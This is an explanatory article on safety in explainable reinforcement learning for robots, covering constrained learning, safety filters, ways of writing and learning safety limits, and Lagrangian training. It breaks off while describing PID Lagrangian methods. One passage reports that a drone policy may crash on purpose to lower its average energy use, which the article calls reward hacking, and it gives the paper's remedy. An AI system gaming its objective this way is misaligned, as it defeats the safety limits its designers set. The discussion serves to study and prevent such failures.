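# Safety in explainable reinforcement learning for robots: constrained learning, constrained execution and safety assurance

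## Learning robots, safety limits and explanations

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring a high total score. Engineers have used RL to teach robots to walk, grasp objects and drive through buildings, and to teach drones to race. The basic method does not keep the robot within safe limits during training or afterwards, a problem studied in the field of safe RL. What the robot learns is also usually stored in a neural network, which people cannot read the way they read ordinary program code. Explainable RL is the field that works on this second problem.

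### A delivery robot

One example is a hypothetical wheeled robot that carries parcels from a mail room to offices, along corridors where people walk. The details come from a similar set-up in *FlashNav*, where Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained real wheeled robots to reach a goal without hitting anything.

The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving, where the walls are and where each person is heading. The robot's sensors pick up only part of this. In Wang and colleagues' design, the observation consists of the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction, the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's current speed. The *action* is a forward speed and a turning rate, which a low-level controller converts into wheel motion. The *reward* is the score after each step: plus 10 for reaching the goal, minus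 10 for a collision, and otherwise twice the distance the robot has moved closer to the goal.

A *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Here the policy is a network with four hidden layers of 100 units each, with 30,000 numerical weights between those layers alone. The network is tiny by current standards but still far too large for a person to follow.

Training needs some way to judge a situation before the run is over. The *value function* does this. It gives the total reward the robot can expect from a state $s$ onwards if it follows policy $\pi$:

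$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \,\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first step out of $s$, $r_1$ the reward for the next step, and so on. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that may happen while the robot follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A spot two metres from the right office door has a high value, which is lower if a trolley stands across the corridor. The Q function gives the expected total if the robot first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. Many algorithms train two networks, a critic that estimates these values and an actor that is the policy itself. Training adjusts the actor to favour actions that have high values according to the critic's estimates.

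The mathematical framework for all this is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five items: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward, and the discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Real robots fit this model imperfectly. A person standing behind an open door, for example, is part of the state but missing from the robot's observation, so roboticists usually work with a partially observable version of the model.

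The reward above already penalises collisions, but a run that ends in one can still score higher than not setting out. Suppose the office is 30 metres away, and ignore discounting for now. A robot that arrives safely collects about 70 points, 60 for progress and 10 for arrival. A robot that covers 20 metres and then hits somebody collects 40 minus 10, which is 30. A robot that never leaves the mail room collects nothing. Discounting does not help, because the collision comes last and its penalty shrinks the most. Arriving safely still scores best, and in Wang and colleagues' simulated training the penalty was enough: their policies reached a 100% success rate over the latest 100 attempts. But a robot that maximises this score will hit someone whenever doing so gains enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

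### Why training starts in simulation

A learning system has to try actions whose results it does not know to find out which ones work well. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) name this exploration as one reason why RL does not guarantee safety during learning. They add that RL does not guarantee safety afterwards either, when the system takes the best action it knows.

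Exploration does little harm in a board game. AlphaGo, the RL program that mastered Go, could lose a practice game and start the next one. An untrained delivery robot in a real corridor would begin by driving more or less at random. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that real attempts use up time, equipment, energy and often a person's effort to supervise and reset, and that a failure can damage things or leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue its plan. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on physical machines. The researchers started from policies trained in simulation because they considered learning from scratch on hardware unsafe and slow, and they still needed people on hand for resets and safety.

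Most robot learning happens in a simulator first. Training there can be fast. On a single consumer graphics card, Wang and colleagues' policy for a small round robot first reached 100% training success after an average of 16.8 seconds. They then ran their policies on real wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots with no further training, so every collision during training happened in simulation. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, surveyed real-world successes and found that the more mature ones had mostly followed this route.

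Training in simulation leaves a *sim-to-real gap*, because simulated images, physics and sensor noise never quite match the real ones. Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, measured this gap on a transport robot in an industrial test facility. Training in a detailed digital copy of the site, with artificially photorealistic images added, raised the success rate of learned navigation in the real facility from 65.3% to 91.7%. The manufacturer's conventional navigation software was 8.3 points better, which puts it at 100%. The learned navigation still failed in one run in twelve, which is a lot for a robot working among people, even though a failed run need not be a collision.

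People are the hardest part to simulate. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) attributes failures after simulation-to-real transfer to human behaviour that the simulator did not model, noisy perception, and people hidden from view. In *NavIsaacLab* (2026), a wheeled robot trained entirely in simulation steered around pedestrians in a busy school corridor and a crowded lobby. These two demonstrations are encouraging because they show that transfer can work, but they do not establish how often it fails.

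Continuing to learn on the real robot can close the gap between simulation and the real world, at some risk. In As and colleagues' tests, a race car that parked correctly in simulation often overshot on the real floor. When they resumed training in the most obvious way, performance could collapse. The critic had learned its values in the simulator and overestimated the value of some actions in the real world. The actor moved towards those actions, which led to situations where the critic's estimates were even less reliable. Updating the actor more slowly and retaining some older data fixed this. The problem still matters for safety because a policy that keeps learning after passing its tests may get worse.

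### Two places to put a limit

A working robot repeats a cycle in which sensors measure the surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller computes motor commands, and actuators move the body. Engineers can impose a safety limit on the model before the cycle starts, or on each action during the cycle.

*Constrained learning* is the first of these. The designers add a second number, the *cost*, and keep it separate from the reward. For the delivery robot, it might be 1 for every moment spent within half a metre of a person. Training then searches for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a stated limit. Researchers formalise this problem as a constrained Markov decision process. The limit affects the network's weights during training. Once the robot is driving, the cycle is the same as before, and nothing checks the network's output before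 it reaches the wheels. The standard version also limits only the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it over many deliveries and still come far too close to someone on one of them.

*Constrained execution* leaves the policy unchanged and adds a *safety filter* between it and the controller. Suppose the policy proposes 1.2 metres per second past a doorway. The filter calculates that the robot could not stop in time if somebody stepped out, so it sends 0.4 metres per second instead or orders a *fallback action* such as braking. It runs this check on every cycle, whatever the policy has learned. Kushwaha and colleagues note that limits which must hold at every step are hard to learn, so engineers often enforce them with an outside filter. The filter's weak point is that it needs a model of what can happen next. Könighofer and colleagues, writing about a kind of filter called a *shield*, stress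 that its guarantees hold only relative to that model. If the model omits doorways, the filter will not slow the robot for people who might step out of them.

Könighofer and colleagues count reward shaping as a third approach to safe RL. The 10-point collision penalty is an example, and the arithmetic above shows why people looked for stricter methods.

### What counts as an explanation

If the robot stops in an apparently empty corridor, there are two ways to explain why. One is to give the robot an *interpretable policy* that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree with the rule "if something is within a metre ahead and the left side is clear, steer left". The other is a *post-hoc explanation*, which is produced after training without changing the policy. For example, an image might mark the laser readings that most influenced the decision to stop.

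Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A *local* explanation concerns one decision, such as this stop. A *global* explanation describes the whole policy, which Amitai and Amir refer to in *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* as the agent's overall strategy or behaviour. A person whose way the robot is blocking needs a local explanation, while a facilities manager deciding whether to let ten of these robots into a hospital needs a global one. A small decision tree can provide both, since the whole tree describes the policy and a single path through it explains one decision.

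A post-hoc explanation may not be accurate. *Fidelity* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the policy actually does. A common technique is to train a decision tree to imitate the network and then read the tree. One simple measure of the tree's fidelity is the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the network. This measure can be misleading because situations that are rare in the data have little effect on the average. A tree that agrees with the network 98 times out of 100 may disagree with it in the two situations where a person steps out of a doorway.

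Decision trees that imitate a network more faithfully tend to be harder to read. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) describes this trade-off in work on a Mario video game, where deeper trees came closer to the network's performance but were harder to interpret. Saulières classifies imitation trees as interpretable policies, but the field has no agreed classification, so terms vary between papers. For safety, it matters whether the tree or the network controls the robot. A tree that replaces the network is itself the policy, so its fidelity is no longer an issue, but if the network stays in control, the tree is a description of it and may be wrong.

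### Safe and explained are different properties

A robot can be safe but hard to understand. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that a shield is usually a large lookup table that lists the allowed actions for each state, and there may be thousands of states. They consider such a table almost as hard to understand as the network it restricts. There may have been a good reason for the delivery robot to stop in the empty corridor, but the table would show only that braking was the one action allowed.

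A robot can also be well explained and unsafe. For example, its complete policy might be to drive at full speed if the laser shows more than 30 centimetres of free space towards the goal, and otherwise to turn left. Anyone can read this policy, and its fidelity as an explanation is perfect because it is the policy itself, but the robot will run into people. Reading it improves safety only if someone notices the danger and acts, for instance by keeping the robot in the mail room.

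Safety claims about these robots therefore need sorting by the kind of evidence behind them. A proof can guarantee that no collision will occur, provided the world behaves like the model in the proof. A collision rate measured over a thousand test runs applies to a new building only to the extent that the tests resembled it. A readable account of the policy is useful because it makes faults easier to find, but it provides neither a guarantee nor a collision rate, and people easily mistake it for one of these.

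### Two fields with separate histories

Safe RL is the older field. Kushwaha and colleagues trace it through Heger's 1994 work on optimising for the worst case, Altman's 1999 theory of constrained Markov decision processes, and Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 limits on the probability of failure. By 2015 there was enough material for a broad survey, in which García and Fernández separated methods that change what the agent optimises from methods that change how it explores.

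Explainable RL borrowed many of its early methods from other areas, including tools for explaining image and text classifiers. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes a marked rise in publications and three other recent surveys. In 2025, Saulières drew on twelve earlier surveys and reviewed more than 250 papers.

According to Rieder and colleagues, methods for explaining RL have mostly addressed why an action earns a high reward, and seldom why it is safe. They describe their own framework, from June 2026, as the first they know of to join explainability with formal safety guarantees for RL. That claim should be read narrowly, because Saulières' survey already covers VIPER, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a network so that engineers can verify properties of the tree, and *xSRL* (2024) has the subtitle "Safety as a Product of Explainability". Even so,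 the fact that such a claim could be made in 2026 suggests that research on explainable RL and research on safe RL had not been in close contact.

Tang and colleagues reported in 2024 that most commercial wheeled robots still used conventional navigation software, partly because learned methods lacked both safety and interpretability. *Explainable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Roth, Manocha, Sriram and Tabassi, 2024), a book-length survey, starts from the same two obstacles: breaches of safety constraints are hard to prevent, and operators want policies and actions that can be explained to them. The survey tries to unify the field's terminology, describes techniques by 12 attributes, and sorts them into 42 categories and subcategories. Some of the attributes correspond to distinctions made above, such as self-explainable versus post-hoc, scope, and explanation accuracy.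 Others concern the audience, the format, or how readable and predictable the result is. None of the attributes is safety, so a technique could do well on all of them even if the robot it describes is dangerous. According to the book's overview, interpretable algorithms reduce risk and increase safety, but a classification of techniques cannot establish that they do.

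## Writing down or learning the safety limits

Constrained learning and constrained execution both need a limit that a computer can evaluate. The delivery robot can't evaluate "do not hurt anyone" because it has no sensor for harm, so an engineer has to pick something it can measure or estimate, such as the distance to the nearest person, and a number that separates acceptable from unacceptable values. The engineer must also decide whether the limit applies to each moment, to a total, to the chance of a breach, or to the order of events. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations. All seven are variants of the first three forms below, and the fourth comes from temporal logic.

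### A limit at every step

The strictest form sets a ceiling $d$ on some quantity $c$ and applies it at every moment:

$$c(s_t, a_t) \le d \quad \text{for every step } t$$

For the delivery robot, $c$ could be its speed, with a ceiling of 1.2 metres per second, or the torque on its wheels. A minimum distance of half a metre to any person works the same way with the inequality reversed. Kushwaha and colleagues use torque as an example because exceeding the limit even once can permanently damage the hardware. The ceiling can also change from step to step, so the robot might be allowed 1.2 metres per second in an open corridor and 0.4 when passing a doorway.

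A robot can respect such a limit and already be in trouble. As Gao and colleagues point out, a robot inside its position limit may be moving too fast to stop before crossing it. Suppose the delivery robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared. From speed $v$ it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, which is 0.72 metres at full speed. If it is driving at full speed towards someone standing 0.6 metres away, it meets the half-metre limit now but cannot go on meeting it by braking. A better limit includes the braking distance:

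$$\text{distance} - \frac{v^2}{2} \ge 0.5$$

At full speed the robot must now start braking 1.22 metres away. This version approximates the *safe set*, the states from which the robot can still avoid every forbidden state. It holds for people who stand still, and the robot would need a larger margin for someone walking towards it.

### A limit on expected total cost

The second form is the limit on average total cost already described for constrained Markov decision processes. As a formula:

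$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

Designers can make the cost start before any harm occurs. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), the robot incurs a cost when it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, so the policy can learn from near misses. The episode ends if the robot comes within a shorter collision distance.

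An example shows how much the average can hide. Suppose the delivery robot should spend at most 20 steps per mission in a forbidden zone in front of the lifts, with no discounting. In 90 of 100 missions it spends 5 steps there, and in the other 10 it spends 100. The mean is

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 100 = 14.5$$

The policy satisfies the constraint comfortably, yet one mission in ten exceeds 20 steps by a factor of five. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, measuring the average exactly would take infinitely many runs, so researchers estimate it from a finite number. Someone who watches ten missions has a 35% chance of seeing none of the bad ones, and would then report a mean of 5.

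Discounting can also hide breaches. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a forbidden step 500 steps into the mission counts for less than a hundredth as much as one at the start.

One remedy is to limit the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), here the average number of forbidden steps over the worst share of missions. In the example, the worst tenth of missions averages 100 steps, so the policy fails a CVaR limit of 20. CVaR is still an average, though over a more relevant group. A stricter remedy is to require every mission to stay within 20 forbidden steps. Wachi and colleagues show that this kind of requirement is equivalent to a limit at every step, if the robot keeps track of its remaining budget. The budget starts at 20, each forbidden step uses up one, and at zero the robot may not take another step in the zone. This rules out the 100-step missions, provided the robot can still get out in time, but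 it usually lowers the reward.

### A limit on the probability of a breach

For some events, such as a legged robot falling over, once is already too often. The natural limit is then on the chance that the event happens at all during a mission:

$$\Pr\left(s_t \text{ is forbidden for some } t\right) \le \delta$$

The probability of a breach depends on what counts as one. In the lift example, it is 1 if any entry into the zone counts, because even the good missions spend 5 steps there, and 0.1 if only spending more than 20 steps there counts.

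This form is hard to use directly in training, so most algorithms use an approximation. Every breach involves at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a breach is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping that expected number below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability below 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost. In a mission of $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step has a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$, each safe step has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this allows at most $\delta$ unsafe steps on average, so the probability of a breach is also at most $\delta$. With discounting, the policy may exceed the limit slightly unless the designers tighten the cost.

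Limiting the expected number of forbidden steps per mission to 0.01 keeps the probability of a breach within the intended 1%, but a robot can be well within that 1% and still fail the limit on expected steps. For example, a robot that enters the zone in one mission out of 1,000, and then stays for 50 steps, has a breach probability of 0.1% but an expected 0.05 forbidden steps per mission.

Limiting the probability of failure can also create an incentive to fail. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that must minimise a quantity such as energy use while keeping the chance of failure below a limit. The usual practice is to average energy use over all runs, including failed ones. A drone stops using its battery once it crashes, so crashing can lower the average, and the optimal policy may crash the drone on purpose as often as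 the limit allows. This is a small case of reward hacking. The paper's solution is to average energy use over the safe runs only.

### A rule over time

Some limits apply to a sequence of events. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a period must stay under a limit. No single state shows whether the vehicle has broken that limit, so the method labels whole stretches of driving as safe or unsafe.

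Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, and some researchers also use it to build readable policies. The variety called signal temporal logic has operators for "always" ($\mathbf{G}$), "eventually" ($\mathbf{F}$) and "until" ($\mathbf{U}$), each with a time window. As *VernaCopter* (2024), a robot planner based on a language model, defines it, $\mathbf{G}_{[k_1,k_2]}\varphi$ is true at time $k$ if $\varphi$ holds at every step from $k+k_1$ to $k+k_2$. With time in seconds, a rule for the delivery robot could be:

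$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\left(\text{distance} < 1 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,(v \le 0.3)\right)$$

The formula is meant to make the robot slow to 0.3 metres per second within two seconds whenever a person is within a metre. But it only requires the speed to drop to 0.3 at some moment in each two-second window, so the robot could slow down briefly and speed up again while the person is still there.

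To follow a rule like this, the policy needs some memory. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the usual technique, which is to convert the formula into an automaton that tracks which obligations are still open, and add the automaton's state to the robot's own. Gao and colleagues note that even an exact proof that a system satisfies a formula does not show that the formula's terms are correctly connected to reality. If the laser misses a child behind a trolley, the software evaluates "distance < 1" as false, and the rule does not require the robot to slow down.

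### Learning limits from demonstrations

Writing limits by hand requires someone to know them all. An algorithm can instead infer them from the behavior of people or trusted controllers that already stay within them. If an operator always steers the delivery robot around a waiting area when the direct route crosses it, entering that area probably violates a limit.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes how *inverse constraint learning* applies this idea when the reward is known. The algorithm alternates between training a policy to maximise the reward under the current estimate of the constraint and revising that estimate to separate the states the policy visits from those the expert visits. For example, if the first policy cuts through the waiting area, the revised constraint forbids that, and the next policy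 tries another shortcut.

Many different constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so methods that learn constraints from demonstrations may not find the one people expect. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods recover the states where failure has become inevitable, rather than the failures themselves. For a robot approaching a staircase, those states include being a metre away and moving too fast to stop. This is useful because the learned limit already allows for braking distance. However, that distance is specific to the robot in the demonstrations, and a heavier robot using the same limit may start to brake too late.

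An older method produces limits that people can read. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) fits a decision tree to expert behaviour alone. The tree draws boxes around the measurements seen in the demonstrations. The algorithm forbids everything outside the boxes and writes the forbidden region as a list of rules. A new policy then trains with a cost of 1 whenever it breaks any rule. Afterwards the algorithm deletes rules that the policy rarely broke during training, on the reasoning that a real constraint is one a robot could earn more reward by breaking. In a toy navigation task, this reduced six rules to one.

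In a simulation built from recorded German motorway traffic, policies trained with the learned rules left the road and collided less often than policies trained with a hand-designed reward. The theoretical support is weaker because the paper argues that the boxes together form a convex region. This is false in general and in the paper's own toy example, where two boxes make an L shape and a point midway between two safe points can lie in the forbidden corner. The measured results do not depend on this claim, but any guarantee derived from it fails.

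The learned rules also depended on the demonstrator's task. Baert and colleagues learned rules from a simple robot driving to a goal, then used them to train the same robot to push a box. Its true safety cost was 54.5, compared with 26.2 using rules learned from pushing. When they used the pushing rules to train the robot to drive to a goal, the cost fell from 27.9 to 4.5, but the reward also fell from 13.9 to 0.5, so the robot was safe mainly because it achieved very little.

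Many learning methods also need examples of unsafe behaviour, or a policy that explores and breaks rules along the way. In October 2026 Zhang, Chou and Chiu, in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, presented a method called CF-KKT that learns the constraint from safe demonstrations only. It first fits a model of how the robot moves. It then uses two sources of information:

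- The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are a standard mathematical test for an optimum under constraints. Where an expert could gain reward by moving slightly differently and does not, a constraint must be holding the expert back. Training favours constraints that account for this.
- The algorithm also takes stretches of 24 steps from the demonstrations, varies the expert's actions at random, and predicts the results with its model. If a variation would have earned more than the expert did, the algorithm treats it as forbidden. The reasoning is that a perfect expert would have chosen the better option if it had been allowed.

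Zhang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated mazes. They had a planner use each learned constraint to find routes, then measured the share of time steps the robot spent in truly forbidden areas. The comparison method, ICSDICE, also received data that could contain violations.

| Maze | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Planner given the true limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
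| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

The last column is above zero in three mazes because the robot clipped corners even when it had a correct map. On five simulated walking and running robots, CF-KKT led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. A four-legged robot with a speed limit went from 87.5 violating steps in 1,000 to 2.8, but a running robot with a position limit still had 54.3. For these robots, the constraint was learned without the benchmark's lower-quality data, but the final policy was trained with it.

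These are large improvements, but rates of 4% to 9% in a maze are still far too high for a robot near people. The reasoning also depends on a near-optimal expert, a known reward and an accurate model. If the operator takes a longer route out of habit, the method may mark a harmless shortcut as forbidden. The opposite error, missing a real hazard, seems more worrying to a safety engineer. The demonstrations contain evidence of a hazard only if the reward would otherwise have drawn the expert towards it. For example, if no delivery ever needed a corridor, the demonstrations would not show that its wet floor should be avoided.

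### Hazards that nobody listed

Homes contain many such hazards. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot could obey a sound rule about keeping its arm away from glassware and still pull the pitcher off the table.

Their October 2026 position paper, which reports no new experiments, argues that robots should keep to their safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when they cannot finish the task. In this case, the requirement not to break things is easy to state, but nobody can list in advance all the physical arrangements in which moving one object breaks another.

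Tsai and colleagues identify three ways protection can fail. The robot can misread the situation, as with the cord. It can lose track of earlier events, for example by wiping a pale chair with a cloth it had used on spilled paint and never finished rinsing. It can also have no safe response, because stopping is itself hazardous with some loads. They cite a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the tilt was about 5 degrees.

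Some evidence suggests that the first problem is harder. Tsai and colleagues describe CORE, which infers safety rules from camera images and then enforces them. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting a boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Thirty trials is a small number, but the result fits the lamp example.

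They propose treating unresolved facts as unknown rather than safe, checking again from another angle or asking the user, and keeping a restriction in force until there is evidence that it no longer applies. Better perception alone may not be enough, since a dangerously hot glass can look the same as a cold one. Testing can find some unlisted hazards before deployment. Gao and colleagues describe methods that search simulated disturbances for ones that cause a failure, but a simulator that doesn't model cords can't produce the accident with the pitcher.

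Tsai and colleagues accept that making robots more capable helps, but argue that it does not remove the need for special safety work. When a task is beyond a robot's abilities, the robot may still be able to fail safely. For example, a robot that cannot deliver a hot drink may still be able to put it down away from people.

### Are readable limits easier to correct?

No list of limits will be complete, so people will have to correct it. Readable limits are easier to correct. An engineer who wants a wider margin can change 0.5 metres to 0.8, while a neural network that represents a constraint has no such number to change. People can also find problems by reading the limits. Baert and colleagues, for example, called one of their motorway rules debatable because it pushed the car towards the left lane when the nearest cars there were far away. But that rule joins nine comparisons with "and",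 and the people who noticed the problem had designed the method, so other readers might have missed it.

The best evidence on other readers is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether every plan that obeyed a set of rules in signal temporal logic would avoid the opponents and win a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid. Participants chose the right answer from three options 45% of the time. They tended to approve both sound and unsound rules, and when a rule set allowed a loss they were wrong more often than right. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People familiar with formal logic scored somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

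Checking every possible plan in a game is harder than checking one speed limit, so the 45% should not be applied to a facilities manager reading "at most 1.2 metres per second". The bias towards approval is more likely to carry over, and in a safety review that is the dangerous error. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. A 2024 follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, also titled *STL*, still calls the logic tricky "even when showing your work".

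Siu and colleagues suggest letting people choose between several candidate rules, with example runs shown next to each. That could well help with the slowing-down rule above, since people would see the fault at once in a recording of the robot speeding up again beside a person. Mohammadinejad and Thomason (2022), in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, built a similar system that uses clarifying questions and a few demonstrations to choose a formula. It usually found the correct one, but the tests used an "oracle" user, who always gives the right answer. Neither experiment had people repair a faulty limit, so the claim that readable limits are easier to correct is plausible but largely untested.

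## Training a policy under constraints

Once a designer has written down the limits, training has to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible without exceeding them. For a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with costs $C_1, \dots, C_m$ and limits $d_1, \dots, d_m$, the problem is:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

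Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is its expected total of cost $i$. Achiam, Held and colleagues note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) that linear programming finds the exact answer when there is a finite set of states and the transition probabilities are known. Neither condition holds for a real robot, so its designers train a neural network and accept an approximate answer.

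### Why a fixed penalty is not enough

Suppose training can give the delivery robot two policies. A fast one earns 10 per mission at a cost of 5, and a slow one earns 6 at a cost of 1. The limit on expected cost is 2. The fast policy breaks the limit, while the slow one uses only half of it. The robot can do better by choosing at random before each mission. If it picks the fast policy with probability $p$:

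$$\text{cost} = 1 + 4p, \qquad \text{reward} = 6 + 4p$$

The cost reaches 2 at $p = 1/4$, where the reward is 7. No other mixture of the two policies earns more within the limit.

Training with a fixed penalty cannot single out the policy that uses the fast option a quarter of the time. If a designer subtracts $w$ times the cost from the reward and trains on the difference, the fast policy scores $10 - 5w$ and the slow one $6 - w$. With $w = 0.9$ the scores are 5.5 and 5.1, so training favours the fast policy all the time and breaks the limit. With $w = 1.1$ they are 4.5 and 4.9, so training favours the slow policy all the time and gives up a point of reward. At $w = 1$ both policies score 5, and so does every mixture of them.

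Achiam and colleagues saw this kind of switch in a simulation where a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. The robot violated the safety constraint heavily with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

The weight of 1 is useful because it is the reward gained for each extra unit of permitted cost. If the limit rose from 2 to 3, the robot could use the fast policy half the time, which would raise its reward by 1 to 8. The weight stays at 1 as long as the limit lies between 1 and 5. Above 5 the fast policy is always allowed, and the weight drops to zero. Mathematicians call this weight the *Lagrange multiplier*. It could help a facilities manager decide whether a limit is worth the lost deliveries. Its size depends on the reward scale, so multiplying every reward by 10 would raise it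 to 10.

The best mixture still has a cost of 5 in every fourth mission, because the limit applies only to the average. An operator may well prefer one steady policy. Suppose a medium-speed policy earns 6.8 at a cost of exactly 2. Its penalised score beats the fast policy's only if $w$ is above about 1.07, and the slow policy's only if $w$ is below 0.8, so no fixed weight selects it. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes the general rule. If one plots the best achievable reward against cost, fixed weights can find only points on the outer edge of the curve and miss any point in a dent.

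*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrol robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the space between them. The robot can do this by choosing with equal probability between the two moves available at each point. But no fixed combination of rewards for visiting the three places ensures that it learns to do so.

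### Letting the penalty adjust itself

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier $\lambda$ that changes during training. It alternates between two updates:

1. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using $J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$ as the objective.
2. Measure the new policy's cost and adjust the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\right)$.

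The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. In the two-policy example, suppose that $\eta$ is 0.15, the multiplier starts at zero, and each policy update finds the better of the two policies for the current multiplier.

| Round | Multiplier | Policy | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 5 | 10 |
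| 2 | 0.45 | Fast | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | Fast | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.35 | Slow | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.20 | Slow | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.05 | Slow | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.90 | Fast | 5 | 10 |

Rounds 4 to 7 then repeat forever. Over each cycle the average cost is 2 and the average reward is 7, which is the best possible result. But no single round's policy achieves it. An engineer who stops training gets the fast policy or the slow one, depending on the round.

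Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their assumptions, the behaviour that the alternating updates produce over time meets the limits and comes close to the best reward, but stopping at a given round does not guarantee a near-optimal policy. They therefore keep updating the multiplier after training. The policy receives $\lambda$ as an extra input, and the deployed robot raises or lowers it according to the costs it incurs. The delivery robot would then alternate between fast and slow periods, meeting the limit only as a long-run average.

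*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves, under stronger assumptions, that the final policy itself converges to the best one. The result applies to policies that explore with random noise during training and run without it afterwards. The proof assumes gradient domination, which roughly means that training cannot get stuck at a poor policy where the slope is flat. This condition is difficult to verify for a neural network controlling a robot.

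In practice the policy changes gradually, so the swings are smoother than in the table, but they do not go away. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces them to the multiplier update, which adds up how far the cost has been above or below the limit. The multiplier grows while the cost is above the limit, so it is at its peak when the cost reaches the limit, and it keeps pushing the cost down. It shrinks only once the cost is below the limit, and when it is small enough for the reward to dominate, the cost rises again.

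*ReLOAD* (2023) adds that very strict and very loose limits seldom cause such swings in practice, because one of the two objectives dominates. In the example, the multiplier never leaves zero with a limit of 5, and with a limit of 1 it settles at a value where the slow policy is always the best choice. The limits in between cause the swings, and they are also the ones for which the trade-off is interesting.

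### Damping the swings

Engineers who build thermostats and cruise controls know this problem well. A controller that responds only to accumulated error tends to overshoot, and the usual remedy is a *PID controller*, which also responds to the present error and to its rate of change. Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\right)$$

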